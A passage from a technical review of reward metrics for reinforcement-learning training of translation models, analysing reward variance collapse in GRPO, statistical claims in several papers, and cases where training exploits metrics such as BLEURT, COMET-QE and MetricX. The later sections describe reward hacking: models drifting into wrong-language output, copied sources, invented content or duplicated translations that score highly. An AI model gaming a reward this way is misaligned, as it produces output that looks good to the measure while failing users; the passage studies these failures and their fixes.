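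The last two rows average results for Italian and Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania with very little digital text. A metric could do well in Italian and fail in Maasai, and the average wouldn't show it. Lavie and colleagues also report that, on special test sets, metrics correlated poorly with human judgements in low-resource languages.

### Literary translation

A metric can also fail on a type of text in a language it otherwise handles well. COMET-Kiwi was trained largely on ratings of news and encyclopedia text, where a fairly literal translation often works well. *DeepTrans*, by Wang, Meng and Zhou, cites two earlier studies that found COMET and COMET-Kiwi agree poorly with human judgements of literary translation.

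Their own results allow a rough check. Five people compared English-to-Chinese translations by four systems, using 200 samples from each of three sources: a collection of literary sentences (most with metaphors or similes), a collection of O. Henry's stories, and Samantha Harvey's novel *Orbital*. They chose the best and worst translations for fluency, accuracy and literary quality. The four systems ranked in the same order for every source and every criterion.

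COMET-Kiwi's average scores put only 10 of the 18 pairs of systems in that order, and guessing would get nine right on average. On *Orbital*, it scored the system that people ranked second more than five points below the other three. GPT-4o, which scored the translations against written criteria for literary quality, got 14 pairs right. That figure is uncertain because the paper lists identical GPT-4o scores for one system on both books, which may be a copying error. Four systems are also too few to measure COMET-Kiwi's accuracy precisely.

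Wang and colleagues therefore used DeepSeek-V3 as the reward. It scored each translation from 0 to 100, using a description of what makes a literary translation poor, good or excellent. It also gave up to two points, with a higher weight, for how thoroughly the model had analysed the sentence before translating it. People ranked the resulting model first. But running the reward model took eight GPUs, as many as the training itself.

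### Testing a new language

Someone who wants to train a model for a new language can check the reward in five steps. The first two need no human raters and can rule out a metric within a day.

1. **Check coverage.** Look for the language in the pretraining lists of both encoders, and then among the languages with human ratings. Run each encoder's tokeniser on a few hundred sentences and count the unknown symbols. If they make up much of the text, the metric can't judge it.

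2. **Test each metric separately.** An average can hide the failure of one component, as it does in Tibetan. Score graded translations with LaBSE and COMET-Kiwi on their own, and include versions with a single small error. Then pair good translations with the wrong source sentences. If a metric's scores barely fall, it is mostly judging fluency. For African languages, AfriCOMET and SSA-COMET are worth testing too, since their developers trained them for these languages. If only LaBSE passes, add a check that the output is in the right language, which LaBSE doesn't provide.

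3. **Collect human ratings of the model's own samples.** One hundred source sentences with four candidates each give 600 pairs to compare, although pairs from the same sentence are not independent. The sentences should be of the type the model will translate. Fifty single ratings would be too few, since a measured correlation of 0.5 could then mean anything from about 0.26 to 0.68. At least two people should rate each candidate without seeing the other's scores.

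The raters also need training. *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026) reports ratings of 50 translations into Kokborok, a language of northeast India. Agreement was 0.67 for two trained evaluators, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.13 for an untrained native speaker.

4. **Compare the metric with the raters on the same pairs.** If the raters agree with each other but not with the metric, the metric is probably at fault. If they don't agree with each other, the candidates may be equally good, or the instructions may be unclear. A second round with clearer instructions and some obviously different candidates can show which it is. Until then, the ratings can neither confirm the metric nor rule it out.

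5. **Use the ratings to improve the reward.** Rosenbaum and colleagues fine-tuned COMET-Kiwi on 300 Hebrew ratings. Changing all of its weights lowered the correlation on new translations from 0.450 to 0.424, while methods that change only a small part of the model raised it to between 0.465 and 0.469. Simply averaging COMET-Kiwi's scores with those of ChatGPT and TransQuest worked better, at 0.525, and needed no training. Any ratings used for fine-tuning can't also serve as the test, so some of them have to be set aside beforehand.

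## Comparing test results with gains after training

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained models for all 13 languages they had tested. Their results show no relation between how well the hybrid reward does on the graded-quality test in a language and how much that language gains from training. If the test identifies good rewards, languages with better test results should gain more.

### Gains in 13 languages

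The researchers trained NLLB-200 in two sizes, with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters, separately for each target language. They ran GRPO for about 3,000 steps, going through about 1,000 English sentences from FLORES-200 three times. Training changed only a small set of weights added to the model, called a LoRA adapter. They evaluated the model on 100 sentences every 50 steps and kept the best checkpoint, then measured chrF++ on 1,012 other FLORES-200 sentences.

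The table is sorted by the larger model's gain. Its last two columns compare that order with the hybrid reward's rank on the graded test, where 1 is the best of the 13 languages.

| Target language | chrF++ before training, 1.3B | Gain, 1.3B | Gain, 600M | Rank on graded test | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | 14.47 | +5.03 | +3.94 | 11 | 100 |
| Basque | 49.88 | +2.57 | +2.44 | 5 | 9 |
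| Swahili | 58.96 | +2.30 | +1.94 | 6 | 9 |
| Turkish | 56.07 | +1.80 | +0.91 | 8 | 16 |
| Tibetan | 26.45 | +1.33 | +3.01 | 12 | 49 |
| Czech | 55.18 | +1.29 | +0.50 | 3 | 9 |
| Bengali | 47.80 | +1.13 | +1.98 | 7 | 0 |
| Simplified Chinese | 21.83 | +1.12 | +1.73 | 10 | 4 |
| Polish | 47.16 | +0.70 | +0.41 | 4 | 25 |
| Arabic | 54.38 | +0.68 | +0.08 | 1 | 81 |
| Japanese | 25.54 | +0.54 | +0.49 | 13 | 4 |
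| Belarusian | 40.57 | +0.14 | +0.36 | 2 | 100 |
| Yoruba | 24.52 | +0.12 | +0.93 | 9 | 16 |

All the gains are positive, but the smallest ones are weak evidence of improvement. In a separate Basque run with only 100 training sentences, a gain of 0.11 was not statistically significant.

Larger gains are uncertain too, because the paper gives only one result per language and model size. The smaller Basque model scored 50.19 in the main experiment, 48.99 in a test of different amounts of training data, and 51.03 in a test of different KL penalties. The settings appear nearly the same in all three, although the runs may have differed in length or evaluation method. A difference of less than a point between two languages is therefore weak evidence.

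The paper gives a second set of starting scores for the 600M model in its comparison with supervised training. Basque starts at 52.69 there instead of 47.75, and only Tibetan has the same score in both places. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the higher scores may come from plain chrF, which doesn't count word matches. The table above uses the paper's complete results, which cover both model sizes.

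### Do weak baselines or good test results predict larger gains?

In Garcia-Estrada and colleagues' results, languages where the untrained model (the baseline) was stronger tended to gain more. The Spearman correlation between baseline and gain was 0.28, or 0.67 without Traditional Chinese. They conclude that gains tend to be largest where the baseline is weakest and the reward's discriminability is highest, but these correlations contradict the part about baselines.

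The paper gives no correlation for the second half, but the squared differences in the table add up to 422, and without ties Spearman's formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 422 / (13 × 168) = −0.16

Here are the same calculations for both model sizes:

| Correlation with gain | Sign the claim predicts | 600M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 13 languages | negative | −0.29 | 0.27 |
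| Baseline, without Traditional Chinese | negative | −0.10 | 0.62 |
| Discriminability, 13 languages | positive | −0.57 | −0.16 |
| Discriminability, without Traditional Chinese | positive | −0.52 | −0.03 |

The recomputed values for the 1.3B baseline are slightly lower than the published ones. The researchers also report that the correlation of 0.67 stays significant when any one of the 12 languages is left out. However, with the values in their table, the correlation falls to 0.55 when Swahili is left out, which is not significant (p = 0.08).

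With only 13 languages, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.56 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the −0.16 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.43. The −0.57 for the smaller model just passes the threshold, but it is one of eight correlations in the table, so it is weak evidence that a better test result leads to a smaller gain. The discriminability values are also close together (0.864 to 0.964), so many of the ranks could change with another 50 test sentences. The data don't rule out a moderate relation between test result and gain, but they don't support one either.

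Baseline scores are hard to compare across languages. Four of the five lowest are in languages written without spaces between words, where chrF++ can hardly find matching words, so a low score may reflect the script more than the quality of the translation.

A second experiment avoids this problem, because it changes the baseline within each language. The researchers trained the 600M model to translate from Spanish into seven of the languages. The baselines were on average 5.6 points lower than when translating from English, so if the claim were right, the gains should have been larger. Five of the seven gains were smaller, and the other two were larger by only 0.11 and 0.04. For Basque, the gain fell from 2.44 to 0.94. This test isn't perfect either, since the reward may work less well with Spanish source text.

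In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri (2026) trained the same two NLLB models in six languages, using GRPO with a different reward. For the 1.3B model, the largest gains were in Russian (+5.06), which had the strongest baseline, and the West African language Dyula (+4.73), which had the weakest.

### Supervised training as a predictor

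Gains from supervised training predict gains from GRPO much better than the graded test does. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues also trained the 600M model on human translations of the same sentences, using the same kind of adapter. After three passes, the gains from this supervised training have a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with the gains from GRPO.

Supervised training does not use LaBSE or COMET-Kiwi. The differences between languages therefore probably come mostly from the base model, the training sentences and how chrF++ treats each language, and much less from how well the reward works for each language.

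This also casts doubt on the paper's explanation of what limits the gains. With 1,000 sentences in Traditional Chinese, supervised training reached 16.86 chrF++ and GRPO reached 16.79. The researchers write that both methods approach the "reward discriminability ceiling", but supervised training has no reward, so that ceiling can't limit it. The small adapter or the small number of sentences could limit both methods.

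### Arabic, Belarusian and Swahili

Arabic had the best result on the graded test, but the smaller model gained only 0.08 in Arabic. The researchers attribute this partly to a strong baseline that left little room for improvement. However, Czech, Turkish and Swahili started higher and gained more. With Spanish sources, the Arabic baseline was almost 12 points lower, but the gain was still only 0.12. In one comparison, supervised training raised the Arabic score by 1.27 points and GRPO raised it by 0.10, so there was room for improvement. The 1.3B model gained 0.68 in Arabic, so the Arabic results are weak but not the consistent failure that the paper describes.

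Belarusian had the second-best test result and also gained very little, at 0.55 points with GRPO. Supervised training added only 0.43 points, so the reward is not the obvious cause. Without the supervised run, the small gains in the two languages would seem to have the same cause.

Swahili has the strongest baseline and the third-largest gain at 1.3B. The researchers suggest that high discriminability partly made up for the strong baseline. But Swahili's discriminability of 0.945 is 0.015 above the mean, which is less than the margin of error, and five languages score higher, including Arabic and Belarusian. Their explanation also fits almost any result, because it allows either factor to offset the other.

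### Traditional Chinese

Traditional Chinese has by far the largest gain but a below-average test result. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues attribute its weak baseline partly to a known defect in NLLB-200, which confuses Traditional and Simplified characters. They cite this as a reason for leaving the language out of the second correlation.

The source they cite, which they attribute to the wrong authors, doesn't document such a defect. In *An Open Dataset and Model for Language Identification*, Burchell, Birch and colleagues (2023) studied programs that identify a text's language. One came from the NLLB project but is separate from the translation model, and the confusion the paper describes is between Traditional Chinese and Yue Chinese (Cantonese).

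Some evidence also suggests that NLLB rarely produces Simplified characters when translating into Traditional Chinese. *Context-Aware Subtitle Translation on CPU* (Wong and Weng, 2026) checked ten systems' translations of 1,820 English subtitles into Traditional Chinese. Only 2.0% of the output from the 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB-200 contained characters that a Simplified-to-Traditional converter would change, the lowest share of the ten. This result may not hold for smaller versions of the model or for text longer than most subtitles. A panel of two language models preferred Google Translate's version to NLLB's for 91% of the subtitles, so NLLB's translations can be poor even when they are in the right script.

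Omissions may be part of the problem. At least one user has found that the 600M model left out part of a text in Traditional Chinese but not in Simplified. If this happens often, the large gain is less surprising, because COMET-Kiwi detects omissions well and even a fairly coarse metric can help correct gross errors. An analysis of which errors disappeared during training could confirm this, but the paper doesn't include one.

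The gain for Traditional Chinese also distorts the averages by grammar type. The three isolating languages gained 2.09 points on average with the 1.3B model, more than any other type. Without Traditional Chinese, their average gain is 0.62, lower than that of the fusional languages.

### Yoruba

After training, the larger Yoruba model scored 0.12 higher on chrF++ but 0.006 lower on COMET-22, the learned metric that compares a translation with a reference. The researchers suspect reward hacking. That is possible, but the evidence is weak because both changes are tiny and the paper doesn't show how much the reward rose.

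COMET-22 may also be unreliable in Yoruba. After the smaller model was trained on human translations, its chrF++ score rose by 1.56 points, but its COMET-22 score fell by 0.022, a larger drop than after GRPO. Either the human translations made the model worse, or COMET-22 penalises changes that bring the output closer to human translations. A Yoruba speaker would have to compare the translations to determine which is true.

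In another experiment, the researchers trained on 10,000 English news sentences. They write that only Arabic got worse on FLORES-200 at the best checkpoint, with a change of −0.13 for the smaller model, but their results also show a change of −0.12 for the larger Yoruba model.

### Reward variance collapse

The most serious failure was in the same experiment, where both Tibetan models fell below 2 chrF++ without early stopping and their output became practically useless. The 600M model's best checkpoint had gained 2.47 points, and the 1.3B model's had gained 0.68.

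Garcia-Estrada and colleagues attribute this to reward variance collapse, which would work as follows:

1. At first, the 12 candidates for a sentence differ a lot, and their scores reflect large differences in quality.
2. Training makes high-scoring translations more likely, so the candidates become more alike and their scores move closer together.
3. The order of the candidates now depends largely on the metric's errors, but because GRPO rescales the gaps, the updates are almost as strong as before.
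4. Over thousands of steps, these updates push the model towards degenerate output.

In the invented group of four candidates used earlier to explain GRPO, the top one had an advantage of 1.40. Suppose that late in training the gaps are a hundred times smaller, with rewards of 0.8007, 0.8001, 0.7999 and 0.7993. Including the stabilising constant of 0.0001, the top candidate's advantage is now

0.0007 / (0.0005 + 0.0001) = 1.17

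The push towards it is only a sixth weaker. The constant weakens the push substantially only when the standard deviation is much smaller. At a standard deviation of 0.00001, the same relative lead gives an advantage of 0.13.

The paper describes the result as small reward differences turning into large updates. That is slightly misleading, because an advantage in a group of 12 can't exceed about 3.3, however small the standard deviation. The individual pushes don't grow, but they depend less and less on quality. Suppose the metric's random error has a standard deviation of 0.01:

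| Spread of true quality in the group | Spread of scores | Correlation of advantage with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.98 |
| 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.71 |
| 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.20 |

Two papers on training language models describe the same weakness. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the error of a GRPO update. This limit rises tenfold if the reward variance falls to a tenth and the noise stays constant. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving out the division by the rewards' standard deviation improved both the quality and the variety of the output when the reward was a noisy learned score. It made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise.

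It is less certain that this ruined the Tibetan models. The paper gives no standard deviations from training, and the causation could run the other way, since a model that has already started producing the same nonsense for every sample will also get nearly identical rewards. Readers could tell which came first from a log of the reward's spread and sample translations.

The researchers consider the constant of 0.0001 sufficient for 3,000 steps but not for 10,000. However, the Yoruba model trained from Spanish on the shorter schedule ended 3.43 points below its baseline, although its best checkpoint was 0.11 points above it. A larger constant might help. With 0.01, the top candidate in the example would get an advantage of only 0.07, but it would still get 1.17 if the gaps between scores were a hundred times as wide. Another option is to skip groups whose scores are nearly equal.

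Checkpoint selection limits the loss of quality, but it needs a reliable score. The paper doesn't specify which score was used to choose the best checkpoint. If it was chrF++, the method needs reference translations for 100 sentences in each language. That is a small requirement, but it means the method isn't quite "reference-free". If it was the reward, the selection may miss a decline in quality that the reward doesn't reflect.

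### Why accuracy doesn't determine the gain

A reward can rank candidates correctly and still work poorly for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, however accurate a reward is, learning can be very slow if the reward gives nearly the same score to all the outputs a model is likely to produce. It also proves that the best reward for one model may be a bad choice for another, because the two models produce different outputs.

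They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with seven rewards, using one high-quality reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. After one pass through the data, the improvement measured by the stand-in had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward's variance on the model's own outputs, −0.28 with its accuracy on those outputs, and 0.94 with a combination of the two. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because there were only seven rewards and the researchers had deliberately made one of them perfectly accurate with a low variance. They also found that inaccurate rewards can lead to reward hacking in longer training.

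Unlike GRPO, the training method in this experiment doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing by it should offset part of the slowdown but makes the updates noisier.

The translation results fit the point about different models, because gains in the same language varied with model size. Tibetan gained 3.01 points with the 600M model and 1.33 with the 1.3B model, while Turkish gained 0.91 and 1.80. Like any test that leaves out the model being trained, the graded test cannot predict these differences. It uses the same prepared candidates for every model, so it gives each language a single value.

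### Using the test before training

The graded test is still useful for ruling out a metric that can't distinguish good translations from nonsense, as COMET-Kiwi can't in Tibetan. It may also give some warning of instability. The two collapses that Garcia-Estrada and colleagues report were in Tibetan and Yoruba, the two languages in which COMET-Kiwi on its own did worst. The hybrid reward's results gave much less warning, and in Yoruba they were about average.

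The researchers say high discriminability is necessary but not sufficient for large gains. Their data can't show that it is necessary, because the hybrid reward passed the test in every language. Tibetan had the second-lowest discriminability but the second-largest gain at 600M.

A better test of whether the reward matters is to change only the reward and keep the language and model the same. Attia and Fikri did this with a reward that needs no metric for the target language. Their model translates an English sentence into the target language and back, and the reward measures how closely the result matches the original. Across six combinations of language and model size, chrF++ rose by an average of 2.47 points when the reward used chrF++ to measure the match and 1.60 when it used BLEU. Measuring the gain in chrF++ favours the chrF++ reward, but the comparison still shows that the choice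 of reward can change the gain considerably.

A developer could run the same comparison with LaBSE alone, COMET-Kiwi alone and the hybrid. Each run would need at least 500 source sentences, since Garcia-Estrada and colleagues found no significant gains with fewer. Repeating each run two or three times would show whether results vary more between rewards than between identical runs. If the same sentences have reference translations, the developer could also do a supervised run to help interpret a small gain. If supervised training improves the model and GRPO doesn't, as in Arabic, the reward is a likely cause, but if neither improves it, a better metric may not help.

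## Detecting training that exploits the metric

A metric's scores can match human ratings before training and diverge from them during it, because training makes the model produce more of the kinds of output that the metric overrates.

Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's outputs is in the wrong language, and the metric scores such outputs slightly above good translations. In a test of 1,000 translations, one overrated output hardly changes the correlation with human ratings. But Garcia-Estrada and colleagues drew 12 samples at each of about 3,000 training steps, so a run like theirs would produce about 36 such outputs. Each would probably have the highest score in its group, so training would reinforce it most strongly.

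For reinforcement learning that doesn't rescale rewards, a standard formula describes where this leads. With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal end point of training gives each output

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

If β is 0.01 and the wrong-language outputs score 0.05 above all others, their share grows from 0.1% to 13%. If the gap is 0.10, their share grows to 96%. GRPO's rescaling changes these figures, and a short run stops well before the end point, but a rare error can still spread in the same way.

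Garcia-Estrada and colleagues tried four KL weights from 0 to 0.05. The best chrF++ score varied by only 0.19 points in Basque and 0.61 in Traditional Chinese. They conclude that the small adapter kept the model from drifting even without a KL penalty. The short training schedule may also have helped.

### Two early demonstrations

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used training to look for weaknesses in metrics. They first trained ordinary translation models between English and German, Chinese and Finnish. They then continued with minimum risk training, an older method in which the model generates several candidates (here 12) and training reduces the expected loss:

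expected loss = Σ P(candidate | source) × loss(candidate)

The loss is high when the metric's score is low. Each training run used one metric in the loss, and the other metrics' scores were tracked. The table shows some English-to-German results, measured when the training metric peaked. A change beyond −100% means that the score became negative.

| Metric used for training | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET |
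|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | −100% | +15% | −435% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −80% | −574% |
| COMET | −15% | +2% | +13% |
| UniTE, with source and reference | −39% | −2% | −4% |

The model trained with BLEURT translated more than a third of the 3,003 test sentences as one of two almost identical German texts praising a hotel's location and staff. BLEURT gave this text 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when it was a wish for sunshine. The training data contained many hotel reviews, which made such sentences easy for the model to produce. BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, led a German-to-English model to repeat "Mallorca!" over and over.

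BLEURT caused no such collapse for translation into English, so whether a metric fails can depend on the translation direction. For English to German, BLEURT's score kept rising for 5,750 steps, while COMET and both versions of UniTE peaked within 600. An unusually long rise may therefore be a sign that training is exploiting the metric.

Averaging BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET stopped the repetition. Yan and colleagues measured repetition by the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when every source sentence gets a different translation. For 3,003 sentences, the maximum is log₂ 3,003, or 11.55 bits. Both combinations reached this maximum, while BLEURT alone reached 6.58 bits. But a second metric helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weakness, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reveal a defect common to all the metrics.

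These metrics compared translations with references, except BARTScore, which in some directions compared them with the source. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem with reference-free metrics trained on human ratings. They fine-tuned their model on the highest-scoring of eight translations it generated for each source. With COMET-QE-DA, a predecessor of COMET-Kiwi, the reward rose while BLEURT fell in three of four settings.

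For a Chinese heading about the rules for drinking Red Label whisky, a correct English translation scored 2.84, while a version that added five invented rules scored 5.60 and a German translation scored 4.58. Such errors were rare early in training but could increase sharply near the end, so a check after the first few hundred steps may miss them.

He and colleagues then excluded candidates that were in the wrong language or whose length relative to the source was outside an acceptable range. Here are their results for NLLB-200-1.3B in the low-resource setting, with COMET-QE-DA as the reward:

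| Direction | COMET-22 before and after | BLEURT before and after | BLEURT with the exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 83.1 → 85.2 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 71.3 |
| Ukrainian to English | 71.1 → 64.7 | 62.7 → 33.2 | 67.0 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 73.2 → 70.5 | 61.5 → 29.7 | 70.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3 → 73.8 | 43.4 → 30.1 | 55.1 |
| Mean | 71.2 → 73.6 | 59.4 → 41.4 | 65.9 |

Without the exclusions, COMET-22 rose by 2.4 points on average while BLEURT fell by 18.0. When He and colleagues read the outputs, they found many in the wrong language. The average rise in COMET-22 came mostly from Czech-to-Ukrainian translation, where the metric rose by 16.5 points while BLEURT fell by 13.3.

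### What happened with MetricX as the only reward

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO and a much newer metric, MetricX-24, to study the problem. They trained language models on 254,000 untranslated sentences, mostly using LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open model for about 100 languages. The basic reward was the metric's reference-free score, which ranges from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). They added two checks to this reward and called the result WALAR.

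They tested the models on 1,414 language directions, translating into and out of English, Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Swahili. The table shows spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts word pieces, and xCOMET. Here, xCOMET used a reference translation and gave any output in the wrong language the lowest possible score.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average tokens | spBLEU, out of the seven | spBLEU, into the seven | xCOMET, out of the seven | xCOMET, into the seven |
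|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 18.81 | 65.73 | 69.46 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 3.27 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 13.71 | 70.84 | 72.95 |
| WALAR | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 20.87 | 70.25 | 72.43 |

With MetricX as the only reward, the trained model produced more than nine in ten outputs in the wrong language. With a language check added, it scored well above the untrained model on xCOMET but below it on spBLEU. Someone who looked only at xCOMET would have chosen this version over WALAR.

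The table's two xCOMET scores for the untrained model don't match the paper's detailed results, which average 62.89 and 67.05, but the WALAR scores do. The gains are therefore probably about 2.4 to 2.8 points larger than the table suggests.

### How each failure gets a high score

Liu and colleagues give MetricX scores for five sentences with different kinds of errors:

| Intended direction | Wrong target language | Still in the source language | Added content |
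|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese, gymnastics | −2.36 (Korean) | −3.08 | −2.05 |
| English to Chinese, doorbell | −3.59 (Japanese) | −0.66 | −3.70 |
| English to Spanish | −1.85 (Portuguese) | not given | −3.11 |
| English to Polish | −3.52 (Slovak) | not given | −3.17 |
| French to German | −0.35 (Italian) | −0.37 | −0.29 |

All these scores are close to the top of a 25-point scale. The paper doesn't give scores for good translations of the same sentences, so the examples show that MetricX gives good scores to translations with these errors, but not that it scores them better than good translations. The 92.43% figure is better evidence of that.

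An output that copies or paraphrases the source preserves its meaning and is usually fluent, so it can get a high score from a metric that compares meaning but isn't given the requested language. An accurate translation into the wrong language can score highly for the same reason. Switching to a language it writes well may be an easy way for a multilingual model to raise its score, which would explain why training spread this error so widely.

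Added content is harder to detect because it often fits the topic. The Spanish translation of a sentence about drug-resistant tuberculosis added an explanation, absent from the source, of which treatments the disease resists. Such a translation may still score well on a metric because it is fluent and plausible. Liu and colleagues also list missing content among the failures but don't show an example.

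In one failure, the model wrote its translation twice. MetricX can work with or without a reference, and it receives the source, translation and reference as one joined text, so it can treat the second copy as a reference that matches the first. In a preliminary experiment, a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, did this in every case, but the two 8-billion-parameter models didn't.

COMET-Kiwi might have a similar weakness. Rei and colleagues trained it with reference translations in the first phase, then with only sources and translations in the second. Nobody seems to have tested whether a repeated translation still raises its score, though a developer could do so in minutes.

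### The repair

WALAR calculates the reward in four steps.

1. A program called MaskLID finds passages in another language and masks them. A second program, GlotLID, identifies the language of the rest. If it isn't the target language, the reward is −25 and the remaining steps don't matter.
2. MetricX scores the translation from −25 to 0.
3. A multilingual encoder, BGE-M3, turns each source and target token into a vector. Two tokens count as aligned if their similarity, converted to a probability, exceeds 0.001 in both directions. With W aligned pairs, m source tokens and n target tokens, precision is W/n and recall is W/m.
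4. The alignment score is the F1 of precision and recall, and the reward is MetricX + 20 × F1.

MaskLID is necessary because copied source words align perfectly with themselves, so a model could otherwise raise its alignment score by leaving some words untranslated. GlotLID alone often missed such mixed-language output.

The F1 formula simplifies to

F1 = 2W / (m + n)

If a 10-token source and its 10-token translation have 9 aligned pairs, the F1 is 0.90. If the model adds 10 tokens that match nothing in the source, the F1 drops to 18/30, or 0.60, which lowers the reward by 6 points. If it instead translates only half the sentence, with 5 tokens and 5 aligned pairs, the F1 is 10/15, or 0.67. These penalties are larger than most differences in the table of errors.

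However, the formula as printed may not detect a repeated translation. If each source token aligns with both copies, the 9 pairs become 18 and the F1 rises to 36/30, or 1.20. The released code may prevent this by counting tokens instead of pairs.

In GRPO, the language penalty also shrinks the differences in advantage between good candidates. In a group of eight where seven candidates have rewards near 12 and one gets −25, the standard deviation is about 12. Two good candidates whose rewards differ by one point then differ in advantage by only 0.08. The model learns to avoid the wrong language but learns very little about which of the other translations is better. This matters less as wrong-language outputs become rare.

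### How much each part contributes

The language check accounts for most of the recovery from MetricX alone, and word alignment accounts for the gain in spBLEU over the untrained model. Liu and colleagues attribute the low spBLEU without word alignment to added content. But those outputs were shorter on average than the untrained model's (79.1 tokens compared with 83.0), which doesn't clearly support this explanation. A few very long outputs may have inflated the untrained model's average, but the paper doesn't report the lengths of individual outputs, which would settle this.

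They also tried six weights for the alignment score on separate validation data:

| Weight | spBLEU | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | −4.38 | 73.58 |
| 5 | 18.32 | −4.82 | 73.99 |
| 10 | 19.21 | −5.17 | 73.44 |
| 15 | 19.55 | −5.15 | 72.85 |
| 20 | 19.71 | −5.27 | 72.53 |
| 25 | 16.66 | −5.35 | 71.09 |

A weight of 5 gives the best xCOMET score and about 80% of the largest spBLEU gain. Liu and colleagues chose 20 because they trusted spBLEU more than the learned metrics, whose scores training may have inflated. That is reasonable, but word alignment rewards literal translations, and spBLEU may favour these too. They also describe 25 as the worst weight on all three metrics, although spBLEU is lower at 0.

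Over all 1,414 directions, WALAR raised LLaMAX from 17.27 to 19.49 spBLEU. Its score from Gemini 3 Flash, which judged the translations with a reference, rose from 57.25 to 67.03, and human annotators preferred the WALAR-trained version in both language pairs they compared. The other two models, Qwen3-8B and TranslateGemma-4B, gained 0.50 and 0.96 spBLEU.

Both the reward and the evaluation use GlotLID to check whether outputs are in the right language. If the model learned to write text that GlotLID misidentifies as the right language, the wrong-language rate wouldn't show it. Checking the outputs with a second language identifier would make that rate more convincing.

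### Would LaBSE close the same gaps?

The hybrid reward includes LaBSE to catch unfaithful translations, but many of the failures with MetricX were faithful translations into the wrong language. The table compares LaBSE with WALAR's two additions. The LaBSE entries are inferences from how it works, not test results, except the entry for a copied source, which is certain because a text's cosine similarity with itself is always 1.

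| Failure | LaBSE | Language check | Word alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied source | gives the maximum score | catches it | gives a high score |
| Correct translation, wrong language | probably gives a high score | catches it | probably gives a high score |
| Added or missing content | probably lowers the score, but by an unknown amount | misses it | catches it |
| Translation written twice | probably reacts little | misses it | may miss it |

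LaBSE doesn't measure whether the output is in the target language, so a good Portuguese translation should score about as well as a good Spanish one. It makes the problem worse for copies of the source, which score 1. If a good translation scores 0.88 on LaBSE, the copy's COMET-Kiwi score must be more than 0.12 lower than the translation's for the translation to earn the higher reward.

COMET-Kiwi may not reliably detect training that exploits the reward metric, because it doesn't check whether the output is in the target language either. In a test by Knowles and colleagues, it scored untranslated English higher than partly Chinese text.

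This weakness may not show in NLLB-200, because the model receives a code for the target language at the start of its output. The code makes other languages very unlikely, so training rarely samples or reinforces them. The chrF++ gains in all 13 languages also make widespread switching to other languages implausible. A general language model is told the target language only in its instructions and could switch more easily, so anyone who uses the hybrid reward with such a model should add a check on the output language.

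Even with NLLB, the language code doesn't fully prevent outputs in the wrong language. He et al. saw many such outputs from an NLLB model the same size as the larger one in Garcia-Estrada et al. However, He et al. had first fine-tuned their model on translated sentences, which may have weakened the effect of the language code.

### Choosing validation metrics

A developer needs scores that don't rise merely because the reward does. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term metric interference for tuning and evaluating a system with the same or related metrics. They tested it with minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which a model generates several candidates and a metric selects the one that agrees best with the others. These are results for English to Chinese with 20 candidates:

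| Selection | COMET-22 | COMET-Kiwi | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model's default output) | 87.22 | 81.23 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| By COMET-22 | 88.38 | 81.95 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| By BLEURT | 87.06 | 81.65 | 74.33 | 38.91 |

Each metric's score rose when that metric was used for selection. COMET-Kiwi scores rose in both cases, although COMET-Kiwi was not used for selection, while chrF fell by more than three points. We can't tell from the averages whether the translations were better but worded differently, or whether the learned metrics share biases that people don't have.

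Pombal and colleagues looked at individual translations. Choosing translations by their COMET-22 score raised that score by almost 2 points on average, even where chrF didn't change. They found a similar distortion when they compared with human scores. At WMT24, a system that used COMET to select translations came first in every language pair in the automatic ranking, but not in the human ranking.

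They didn't test reinforcement learning, but they expect weaker interference when a metric changes the model's weights than when it selects the final output. This fits one of their experiments, in which a model trained on data selected by COMET-Kiwi beat one trained on randomly selected data according to all nine metrics, including chrF and BLEU. But the 18-point BLEURT drop that He and colleagues found suggests that repeated training on a metric's choices can do much more damage than filtering data once.

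Replacing the reward metric with another learned metric may not help much. For pairs that included the WMT24 system, COMET's soft pairwise accuracy against human judgements was 0.828, compared with 0.820 for xCOMET and 0.822 for MetricX. Pombal and colleagues' correction, which predicts the COMET score from other metrics, also reached 0.828 and did slightly better among the best systems, at 0.685 compared with 0.678.

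The accuracy of chrF was only 0.596. A string metric is therefore unreliable for deciding which system is better, though it is useful for warning that training may be exploiting the reward metric.

### COMET-22 and COMET-Kiwi

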